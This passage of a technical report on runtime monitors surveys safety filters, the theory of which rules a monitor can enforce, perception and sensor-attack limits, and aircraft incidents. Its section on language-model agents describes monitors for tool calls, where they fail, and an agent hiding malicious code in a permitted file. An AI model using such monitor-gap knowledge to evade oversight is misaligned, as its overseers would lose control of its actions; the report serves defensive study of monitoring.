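Simplex is the easiest of the five to certify. ASTM International, a standards body, based its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on this design, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a second version made it possible to use filters. Simplex also suits small computers. Its main weakness is that a poor fallback makes the safe set small. Adhikary and Dey address this by designing the fallback and its safe set together, aiming for the largest possible set and recovery within a fixed time. Their method is for plants that a linear model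 describes well near the normal operating point.

Recent work on filters also relies on simplified models. For certain linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues replace the live optimisation with an exact formula and check in advance where a safe action will exist. They demonstrate the method on a plant like the car and on an aircraft model.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) combines two of the approaches. Filters based on a precalculated safe set usually intervene only at its edge, while barrier functions can intervene gradually but need a suitable *h*. The paper's method turns the safe set into a barrier function, with one parameter to adjust how aggressively the filter intervenes. The paper also offers a faster, learned approximation for machines that can't solve even this filter's optimisation in time. The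 formal guarantee applies only to the exact version, so using the approximation puts an unverified learned component inside the monitor.

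## Which requirements a monitor can enforce

All five designs start from an envelope that someone has already written down. Writing one is easy for "don't touch the wall", which defines a set of states. It is harder for "get the passenger to the airport" or "treat all customers alike", and some requirements of this kind are impossible for any monitor to enforce, even one with perfect sensors and brakes.

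The theory of what a monitor can enforce comes mostly from computer security, where the monitor controls a program. The theory's basic unit is the *run*, one complete and possibly infinite history of the system.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. For example, if a car must never touch a wall and touches it at 10:04, backing away at 10:05 doesn't help. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) calls such a violation irremediable.

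A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as a car reaching the airport. It is never violated at any particular moment, because a car that has stood still for a week could still get there.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker give formal definitions in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). *P*(σ) means that the run σ satisfies the property, and σ ⪯ τ means that τ begins with σ.

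Safety: if not *P*(σ), then some finite σ′ ⪯ σ exists such that not *P*(τ) for every τ with σ′ ⪯ τ.

Liveness: for every finite σ, some τ exists with σ ⪯ τ and *P*(τ).

The term "safety property" can mislead, because it includes requirements like "never play the radio", which would hurt nobody if it failed. "The landing gear eventually comes down" is a liveness property, even though people might die if it failed. Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "reach the airport without hitting anything".

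### Halting, inserting and withholding

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The proof relies on three limits of such monitors.

1. The monitor sees only the present run, so the requirement must judge each run by itself.
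2. The monitor can't see the future. If a run is unacceptable so far, the monitor has to halt it even if later steps might redeem it, because the program could stop before taking them. The requirement therefore can't allow later steps to redeem earlier ones.
3. The monitor can reject a run only at some finite moment, so every violation must show after finitely many steps.

A requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

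Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the user goes on waiting. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe.

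Like the clock, a moving car keeps going when its software halts. So although "don't touch the wall" is a safety property, a monitor can enforce it only from inside the safe set, the states from which the car can still be kept off the wall.

Ligatti and colleagues also let the monitor insert actions that the program did not request and suppress ones that it did. With both powers, the monitor can withhold a series of actions while behaving towards the program as if they had happened, then release them once the whole series is valid. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

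Suppose the requirement is that any program that acts must eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce it. A stronger monitor, which can also delay actions, can enforce it by holding back every action until the program requests the audit, then releasing them all. If the program never requests the audit, none of its actions take effect, so the requirement is still met.

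Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for what they call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

A monitor that withholds a program's actions until they meet a requirement cannot enforce "every file that the program opens must eventually be closed". The program could open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never release the actions it had withheld.

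Withholding also fails for actions that depend on the outside world or on time. A monitor can't hold back an email and let the program continue if the program's next step depends on the reply. Steering and braking depend on time, since a steering command that arrives ten seconds late is a different action. A car's monitor can replace a command but can't usefully delay one, so the ability to withhold actions helps much more with software than with vehicles.

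### Requirements that one run cannot settle

A monitor can never observe a car violating the requirement to arrive eventually, because the car could still arrive later. A requirement with a deadline, such as "arrive by six o'clock", is a safety property, so the monitor could in principle take over at the last moment from which the car can still arrive on time. But the fallback would then have to drive the rest of the way, so the engineers would need a driver they could verify, and they used a monitor because they didn't have one.

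A monitor can't enforce a low average error rate, because later correct judgements can always bring the average back down after a run of early errors. A controller that misjudges three of its first ten images has an error rate of 30 percent, but if it judges the next 290 correctly, the rate falls to 1 percent. Average execution time has the same problem, and a set of slides called *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists an average of three seconds among the requirements that a monitor can't enforce.

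No monitor can directly enforce a limit on an average over a whole fleet, such as the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit, because that average can't be measured from one vehicle's run. A monitor can enforce an envelope, and engineers then have to argue that aircraft will leave the envelope rarely enough.

**Equal treatment.** Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. Whether it treated her equally depends on what it would have done with the same application from a man, but that run never took place. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions afterwards, but each refusal may look reasonable by itself. A monitor with its own copy of the software could rerun the application with the sex changed. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the monitor is doing more than watching a run. The rerun gives a clear answer only if the software always makes the same decision on the same input,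 so this is one of the few places where a deterministic controller helps a monitor.

Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret were different. If one program always prints the digit 7 and another prints the last digit of the user's PIN, which happens to be 7, the two runs look identical from outside, but only the second program leaks anything.

Blocking can even cause a leak. A program that prints a random digit reveals nothing about the PIN. But if a monitor blocks the digit whenever it matches the PIN's last digit, anyone who sees a 4 knows that the PIN does not end in 4. Schneider notes that, in general, removing runs never breaks a safety property but can break a secrecy requirement.

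Engineers can often find a safety property to enforce instead.

| Requirement | A rule that a monitor can enforce | What the rule leaves out or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the destination | Always keep enough charge to reach a charging station | The car may never leave the station |
| Low average error rate | No more than three known errors in any 100 consecutive decisions | It does not limit the average over a fleet |
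| Equal treatment | Never give the software the applicant's sex | Other details may reveal it |
| Secrecy | Send no messages after reading a secret file | It blocks harmless messages too |

Only the secrecy rule is strict enough to guarantee the original requirement, and only for leaks through messages. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule of this kind.

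### From a rule to a finite-state monitor

The secrecy rule concerns the order of events, so a monitor needs memory to enforce it. Engineers usually write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as □ ("always from now on") and ◇ ("now or at some later time") to ordinary logic. The rule becomes

□(read → □¬send).

Suppose that once a program reads a certain file, it must never send a message. To build a monitor for this rule, an engineer works out what the rule still requires after each possible event. Until the program reads the file, the whole rule still applies. After that, the remaining requirement is □¬send, which means that the program never sends a message. If the program then sends one, nothing it does afterwards can satisfy the rule.

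| What is still required | Program reads the file | Program sends a message | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(read → □¬send) | Change to □¬send | Allow | Allow |
| □¬send | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The resulting machine, Schneider's first example, has two states, so it needs only one bit of memory however long the program runs. Some safety properties, such as a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its past values, need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider saw no sign that practical rules do.

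For a liveness requirement such as ◇arrive, the same procedure produces a monitor that never intervenes. After any event other than arrival, the remaining requirement is still ◇arrive, so the machine has no entry marked "refuse". The monitor can still recognise success. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) proves that a monitor with a complete record of the past can detect both good and bad events as soon as they happen.

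For a vehicle, engineers combine the machine's state with the state of the plant and calculate a safe set for the combination, for instance by building a shield. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend this approach to rules about rates of change. In their example, a car moves along a road of numbered cells between two walls. The state *s* is only the car's position, so the monitor works out the rest from recent positions:

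speed = *s*ₜ − *s*₍*t*−1₎

acceleration = *s*ₜ − 2*s*₍*t*−1₎ + *s*₍*t*−2₎

jerk = *s*ₜ − 3*s*₍*t*−1₎ + 3*s*₍*t*−2₎ − *s*₍*t*−3₎

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and too much of it can injure passengers. A rule of order *k* (1 for speed, 2 for acceleration, 3 for jerk) involves *k* + 1 successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that the monitor needs to remember only *k* of them, including the current one, because the proposed action determines the next. They also prove that a shorter memory is not enough in general.

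A limit on braking can turn a safe state into a lost one. Suppose the car has just moved four cells, has five free cells before a wall, and may slow by at most two cells per turn. It can move two cells and then stop. If a comfort rule lets it slow by only one cell per turn, it needs six cells to stop (three, then two, then one), so it hits the wall. To save computing, Cano and colleagues solve the speed rules first and discard the lost states before they consider acceleration. This makes more of these rules practical to enforce, but they are all still safety properties, so Schneider's boundary does not change.

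### Agents that use software tools

Language-model *agents* work by calling software tools that send email, transfer money or edit files. The language model is the controller and each tool call is an action, which a monitor can check before it takes effect. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues) translates a company's policy documents into conventional guard code that runs before each call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a language derived from temporal logic to express the procedures that an agent must follow.

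Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant with three rules:

- never transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in one day;
- send nothing after the user withdraws permission;
- never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.

A monitor can check the payment limit exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. If the limit is $500 and the assistant has already sent $450, the monitor allows a transfer of $50 and refuses one of $51. The rule about permission has the same form as the file-reading rule and needs the same two states. The monitor can also check a rule on file paths exactly, by comparing the path with a list.

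The monitor can check only part of the email rule exactly. It can look up the recipient, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information takes a *classifier*, usually another learned model, which can be wrong.

Ray's first theorem assumes that every such question gets a correct answer. It covers deterministic monitors that decide before each irreversible call and never interfere with a run that would have obeyed the rules. These monitors can enforce exactly the safety properties that at least one run satisfies and whose permitted histories they can recognise with their memory. Ray also proves that these monitors are weaker than those of Ligatti and colleagues. For example, a monitor can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" if it can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that must decide at once can't recall a payment it has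 allowed, and if it refuses the payment, it may block a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

Exact rules can still contain mistakes that are hard to find. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can always determine this for a restricted language whose counters only go up, which still covers payment limits, quotas and "authenticate before access".

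### What Tether proves

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run commands on a computer. Tether first runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command reads, writes and tries to send, then commits or discards the results.

Tether gives each file a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and copies the label whenever a command copies the contents. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats information as having flowed between them. This rule is again stricter than true secrecy requires, so Tether blocks some harmless runs. Of the 74 harmless runs it blocked in tests, 17 involved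 commands such as a search through every file, which opened secret files whether or not the agent used their contents.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule engine in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved four properties of it:

- adding a permissive rule never cancels a refusal;
- no other rule can override a policy marked as required;
- the order of the rules makes no difference;
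- a refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy from their tests, for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's working memory if none is there at the start. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. All seven are safety properties. The proofs take actions such as "copy" and "upload" as given, and don't cover the software that infers those actions from the computer's activity, which the team checked by testing.

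Sistla and colleagues accept that Tether can't enforce liveness properties or requirements that compare several runs. Some harm also depends entirely on meaning. For example, an agent might put malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit, which breaks no rule about file access. They estimate that 28.2 percent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in another are beyond any formal monitor, because judging them requires understanding the content.

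### Rules that need a classifier

Whether an action is deceptive depends on what it means, so a monitor needs a classifier to enforce "do nothing deceptive", and a deterministic classifier can be as wrong as any other.

A classifier typically gives each tool call a score, and the monitor blocks calls that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result, to show that there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors for any given information. No combination of classifiers that uses only that information can do better.

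Engineers can still keep the probability of any violation in a task of *H* calls below δ by keeping the probability of missing each violation below δ/*H*. For a 1 percent risk over 20 calls, that is 0.05 percent. Ray proves that engineers can choose a suitable threshold from labelled examples, provided the examples are representative of the violations that will occur in use. The bound weakens if someone can tamper with what the classifier reads, and the chosen threshold may block everything.

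The classifier's error rates don't determine how the monitored agent will behave, either. After a refusal, one agent may stop while another attempts a different violation. Ray proves that two such agents can behave identically in every test run without a monitor.

Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions. To meet a target miss rate of 5 percent, every classifier had to block every instruction. With a target of 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the instructions lacked the context of a real tool call.

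Sistla and colleagues got much better results from Auto Mode, a monitor in the coding tool Claude Code that uses a language model as its judge. It stopped 91.6 percent of harmful runs and 9.7 percent of harmless ones. Given Tether's rules in writing, it stopped 89.2 and 3.5 percent. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and 4.7 percent of the harmless ones. The comparison favours Tether, because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can trace, and the team had refined the rules on runs from the same benchmarks. Even so, the judge missed about a tenth of the harmful runs when it had the rules.

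Social requirements are harder still to enforce. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a system in which one model proposes replies and another checks them against written criteria. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. Somebody first has to translate "be empathetic" into criteria that software can check, and a conversation may go wrong gradually even if each reply is acceptable. Ramnauth and colleagues say their system gives no absolute formal guarantee, partly because social norms are difficult to define precisely.

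### The specification gap

Translation can fail even for an exact rule. Schneider points out that the effectiveness of "no messages after reading the file" depends on how "message" and "reading" are defined. A program may have many ways of sending a message, some deep in the system, and the engineer has to find and list them all.

Good policies therefore take a long time to write. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical rules for SELinux, a Linux security system, took about five years. Formal proof helps, because seven short properties are easier to review than 24 rules with long lists of exceptions. But people also choose the properties, so a danger nobody thought of will be missing from both the rules and the properties.

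Suppose a child is standing five metres in front of the wall. The monitor passes any request that leaves enough room to stop before the wall, so the car can hit the child without leaving its envelope. Engineers can add a rule for people in the road, but until they do, the monitor does not restrict how the car behaves around them.

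## Whether the monitor can see what it must judge

A rule about people in the road protects a child only if the monitor detects the child. The second premise of the guarantee is that the monitor has the true state, but it has only sensor readings, often after other software has interpreted them.

### A sensor that reads three metres too far

In this run, the car's sensor overestimates every distance by 3 metres and nothing else changes. The car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 27 metres away, which the sensor reports as 30 metres away. The controller requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². The monitor receives the same figures as in the earlier run from 30 metres, so it again allows the first request, refuses the second, and then keeps the brakes fully on.

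The car should stop with 2.23 metres to spare, according to the monitor's figures. But it needs 25.76 metres to stop and starts braking only 24.985 metres from the wall, so it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s even though the monitor follows its rule at every check.

A controller that used up the remaining margin would cause a harder crash. If the sensor overestimates the distance by *e* metres, the impact speed can reach √(16*e*), or 6.9 m/s for an error of 3 metres. Errors in measured speed have a similar effect. If the speedometer shows 19 m/s when the car is doing 20, the monitor allows 22.6 metres for a stop that takes 25.

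Engineers can compensate for this kind of fault with a margin if they know how large the error can be. Suppose the sensor never overestimates by more than 3 metres. The monitor can subtract 3 metres from every reading, so it treats a reading of 30 metres as 27, rejects the first request to accelerate, and stops the car 2 metres short of the wall. The proof holds again because the distance the monitor uses is never greater than the true distance.

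The margin also makes the car stop farther from the wall than it needs to, even when the sensor is right. If the sensor can err by 3 metres in either direction, it can report a distance 3 metres too short, and the monitor then subtracts another 3. The car then stops 6 metres from the wall, which is safe but makes it hard to park.

### Errors that no margin covers

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, separate errors of distance from errors of detection. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and uses a learned detector to find obstacles in sonar images. The proof that the vehicle is safe assumes that the detector's distance *D*ₒ is close to the true distance *D*ₜ:

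|*D*ₜ − *D*ₒ| ≤ ε

It also assumes that the detector never misses an obstacle. If the detector misses one, there is no *D*ₒ to correct, so a bound on the distance error gives no protection.

The same is true of the child standing 5 metres in front of the wall. The sensor may measure the distance to the wall perfectly while the detection software misses the child. A margin of 5 metres would cover this child but not one standing 10 metres in front of the wall. To cover a missed pedestrian anywhere on the road, the margin would have to be the whole distance to the wall, so the car could never move.

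The monitor also cannot check whether the detector is right, because it can only estimate the true distance through sensors. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose estimating the probability that each assumption holds and combining the estimates into an overall confidence. Multiplying the probabilities would be wrong in general, since murky water may cause a detector to miss obstacles and misjudge distances at the same time. Their paper outlines this plan but reports no results.

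### Who checks the perception?

Some monitors need little perception. The over-speed shutdown on Koopman and Wagner's vehicle needed only a speed measurement. But no instrument on a car directly measures the distance to the nearest person. Software has to find people in camera images or in LiDAR scans, which measure distances with reflected laser light, and that software is usually a neural network.

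If the monitor uses the controller's perception software, it will miss any child that the controller misses. If it uses its own neural network, engineers have to verify that network, and they added the monitor because they couldn't verify the controller's. A second monitor to check the first monitor's perception would have the same problem.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that designs like Simplex assume the controller is the most complex part of the system, whereas in a self-driving car perception is more complex and more error-prone than control. Simplex provides a simple substitute for the controller but none for the software that interprets the sensors. That software belongs to the *trusted base*, the part of the system that must work for the safety argument to hold. Like other learned software, it has no written specification, and Jackson and colleagues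 judged that verification tools could not yet handle networks of the necessary size.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argues similarly that in aircraft, perception is a strength of neural networks but also the hardest of their uses to verify. He suggests that certification for critical functions begin with networks that take a few numbers as input rather than images. Some engineers accept that the monitor may need machine learning too, while others look for ways to do without it.

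### Taxiing an aircraft with a badly trained network

One way out is to choose a requirement that simpler instruments can check. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, tried this with an aircraft taxiing on the ground. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and steers accordingly. The safety system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily. It had three other ways to estimate the same distance:

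- a GPS monitor that added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time;
- a vision monitor that found the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection;
- an inertial monitor that added up measured accelerations.

One component selected the estimate with the highest confidence, and another then ordered normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, so it avoided some full stops. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

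The team then deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration was based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer's slides don't include the number of runs, missed dangers or needless stops, so the demonstration is evidence that the design can catch a gross fault, but it doesn't show how reliably.

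The three estimates are also less independent than they seem. The vision monitor corrects the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the other two is better, so a mistake in finding the painted line could spread to all three. The inertial estimate gets worse quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 18 metres after a minute.

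The design avoids learned perception in these monitors because runways are fixed and the aircraft carries a database of them. But none of the three estimates would reveal a fuel truck parked on the centre line.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The Collins system had a fourth monitor, which used *novelty detection* to check whether the camera image resembled the network's training data. Cofer used this monitor to help the aircraft recover after a slowdown or halt. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists several versions of novelty detection that use autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data.

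The detector needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and *conformal prediction* is a popular way to set one. Engineers first score *n* ordinary images for strangeness. When a new image arrives, the detector counts how many of those images, *m*, were at least as strange, and calculates

*p* = (*m* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).

With 99 ordinary images and a threshold of *p* ≤ 0.05, the alarm sounds only if the new image is among the five strangest of the hundred. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however the scores are distributed.

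But that guarantee covers only false alarms on ordinary images, not how many strange images go unnoticed. A network can also be wrong about a familiar image or right about a strange one. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a taxiing aircraft failed because it mistook other runway markings for the centre line. The paper also found that the size of the perception error was a poor guide to which situations would end in failure, probably because the planning software could cope with some errors. Its method instead labels an image dangerous if the whole system goes on to fail.

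*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports a different taxiing experiment, run in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. Between 13 and 19 seconds into a run, the researchers began to darken or blur the camera images, and the damage reached full severity within 5 seconds. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop, which it could do without the camera. Even when set to tolerate a risk of only 5 percent, the monitor almost never triggered the fallback wrongly, and over 80 percent of the runs it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. These results are good, but they cover only the kinds of image damage that the researchers chose.

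A network can also output an estimate of its uncertainty, and the monitor can adjust its margin accordingly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a landing network with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, which means they match the frequency and size of its errors. Conformal methods can produce a set of positions that contains the true one with, say, 99 percent probability. A monitor can then approve only actions that are safe from every position in the set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies conformal shields on a simulated taxiing task. These methods restore the margin, but it holds only with a stated probability, and only while the images resemble those the engineers used to calculate it.

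### Making the controller prove its case

Jackson and colleagues instead suggest letting the controller use any perception software, provided it gives the monitor evidence that its proposed action is safe. They call this evidence a *certificate*. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which is often much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

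*Certified Control* requires a monitor to be *verifiable* (small and simple enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (intervening only when necessary) and *sensitive* (preventing accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions). An earlier draft, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, called the last two properties "honest" and "sound".

A conventional monitor for a self-driving car seems able to meet only two of three demands: detecting obstacles, avoiding needless stops, and being simple enough to verify. Snowflakes reflect laser light, so a monitor that brakes whenever a tenth of the LiDAR points are too close will stop the car in snow on an empty road. It may still miss a motorcycle that produces fewer points. Raising the threshold reduces the needless stops but misses more obstacles. A program that separates snow from obstacles could meet the first two demands but would probably be too complex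 to verify.

In certified control, the controller filters out the snow and sends the remaining points to the monitor, each with the sensor's cryptographic signature so that the controller can't invent them. Every point shows that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that

- every point is at least a stopping distance away;
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane;
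- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gaps between beams are 10 centimetres horizontally and 30 centimetres vertically. Any object both wider and taller than this would have blocked at least one beam, so no such object can be within the stopping distance.

This deals with the missed child, which a margin can't do. The monitor rejects the certificate whether the controller includes the points that reflected off the child, which are too close, or mistakes them for snow and removes them, which leaves a hole. This monitor requires evidence that the road is clear, whereas a conventional one assumes it is unless its software detects something.

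The team tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti to imitate snow, and the monitor still accepted certificates when there was enough room ahead. They also used plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered them out. The monitor found the resulting gaps and blocked the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, although 2,064 of those belonged to general-purpose libraries. The team proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic prover to check the geometry for up to about 100 points.

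A second certificate dealt with lane markings. The monitor checked that the proposed lines were parallel, the right distance apart, and matched by edges in the camera image. It caught several mistakes by openpilot, a driver-assistance program, in recordings of real drives. It also rejected correct lines where the markings were faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 metres.

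Lane markings are a convention, so no sensor reading can directly prove that a stripe is a lane marking. Jackson and colleagues mention cars that swerved towards concrete barriers, apparently because bands of sunlight looked like lane lines. They imitated this with a strip of tape on a raised platform that looked like a lane line to the camera. The monitor rejected the tape after the team added a rule that LiDAR points on the line must lie on the ground. But the monitor relied on the controller's software to locate the ground, so it still depended, to a lesser extent, on the system it was checking.

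The LiDAR certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it could miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the points. The experiment did not include the signatures, although a separate timing test signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. Jackson and colleagues also assume that a logical argument can justify the controller's design. Such an argument is difficult to make for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. If a bug prevents the controller from producing a good certificate, the car stops even when the road is clear.

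### When the readings themselves are false

Certified control removes the perception software from the trusted base but leaves the sensors in it, because a signature proves which sensor sent a reading but not that the reading is true.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, asks how many false readings a monitor can withstand. The setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between radio cells. The monitor gets some of its measurements from phones, which an attacker may control. The attacker can set up to *q* measurement channels to any values and can also influence the controller.

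The paper proves that a monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting a system that is well inside its limits if and only if the system is *2q-sparse observable*. This means that with any 2*q* channels removed, the readings from the others over time still determine the state. The theorem assumes a linear model, no measurement noise and no delay in reacting. It also assumes that the controller can drive the system into the states that the false readings would hide.

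Why 2*q* and not *q*? Suppose the car has two distance sensors, one of which may be false. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the sensors report 40 metres and 25 metres. There are two possible explanations:

- the wall is 40 metres away, and the second sensor is false;
- the wall is 25 metres away, and the first sensor is false.

In the first case the car has 15 metres to spare, and in the second it must brake immediately. The readings are identical, so any monitor that uses only these sensors must act the same way in both cases, and either risk a crash or stop needlessly. A third sensor would identify the true state, because two true readings would agree. If each sensor measures the whole state, a monitor needs 2*q* + 1 sensors to withstand *q* false ones.

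The general proof builds two such histories. Suppose the system is not 2*q*-sparse observable. Then there is a change of state, *z*, that shows up on at most 2*q* channels, however long the monitor watches:

*CA*ᵏ*z* = 0 on every other channel, for all *k* ≥ 0.

Here *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and *C* describes how the state produces the readings. Suppose the true state is *x* + *z*, which is dangerous, while *x* would be harmless. The attacker controls half of the 2*q* channels and subtracts the effect of *z* from their readings. The readings then fit the dangerous state with the attacker's channels false and the harmless state with the other half false equally well. Both explanations involve at most *q* false channels, and neither more data nor more computing can distinguish them.

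The monitor can still preserve safety by acting on the worst state that fits the readings, but it may then interrupt the controller when there is no danger. Al-Eryani compared several monitors in a simulated network of six cells, in which a deviation above 1 was unsafe.

| How the monitor responds | Largest deviation | When the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that the attacker prefers | 52.9 | Never |
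| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Falls back when the explanations disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Acts on the worst explanation | 0.580 | Step 13 |

The ordinary estimate survived this attack but has no guarantee against others. Acting on the worst explanation kept the system safe and let the controller run for longer than falling back at the first disagreement. But the attacker can still trigger the fallback at will by pushing the system towards its limit.

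A few trustworthy sensors can be more useful than many doubtful ones. When the base stations contained two counters that the attacker couldn't alter, the simulated system withstood one false channel out of the six that depended on phones. With three such counters it withstood all six, because the counters alone determined the state. A less demanding safety requirement also helps. When the requirement covered only the total load and not the load on each cell, the system could withstand three false channels instead of one.

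These numbers come from a small, simplified model, and Al-Eryani claims only the mechanisms, not the values. The attack also requires very accurate knowledge of the system. A 1 percent error in the attacker's model made the attack detectable in 92 percent of trials.

### Two aircraft with faulty sensors

A broken sensor can do the same damage without an attacker. Two cases involved deterministic flight-control software with no machine learning. Both concern the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

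**Qantas Flight 72.** The Airbus A330 has a function called high angle-of-attack protection, which lowers the nose when the aircraft nears a stall, even if the pilot is pulling up. This is an envelope monitor in this report's sense, with the pilot as the controller. A second function, anti-pitch-up compensation, counters the aircraft's tendency to raise its nose at high speed and high angles of attack.

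On 7 October 2008, an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send brief false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) found that some of these values showed an angle of attack of about 50 degrees, when the real angle was a few degrees. Two flight-control functions responded to them, and the flight computers pushed the nose down sharply. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

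The other two units were working, so the aircraft had enough information to reject the third unit's false data. The computers compared the three values and, when they found a spike, used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it as real. The Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had pushed an aircraft's nose down. Even with enough sensors to find the true state, software can fail to find it.

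**The Boeing 737 MAX.** Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle as certification rules required at high angles of attack. When the angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did not check the pilot's commands against a safe set, so it was not an envelope monitor, although people often call it an anti-stall system.

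MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on Lion Air Flight 610, found that the left sensor was miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators reported that its left sensor had shown 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

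The original MCAS used only one sensor reading, so it had nothing to check a false value against. Boeing's revised version uses both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by too much. A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the new version gives up availability, as Al-Eryani's theorem would require. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

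## Whether the monitor's model of the world is right

Even a monitor with perfect sensors has to predict what the car will do next. The third premise is that the model it uses for this prediction covers what happens. For the car and the wall, the model reduces to one number, the car's deceleration of 8 m/s² under full braking.

### Braking at half strength

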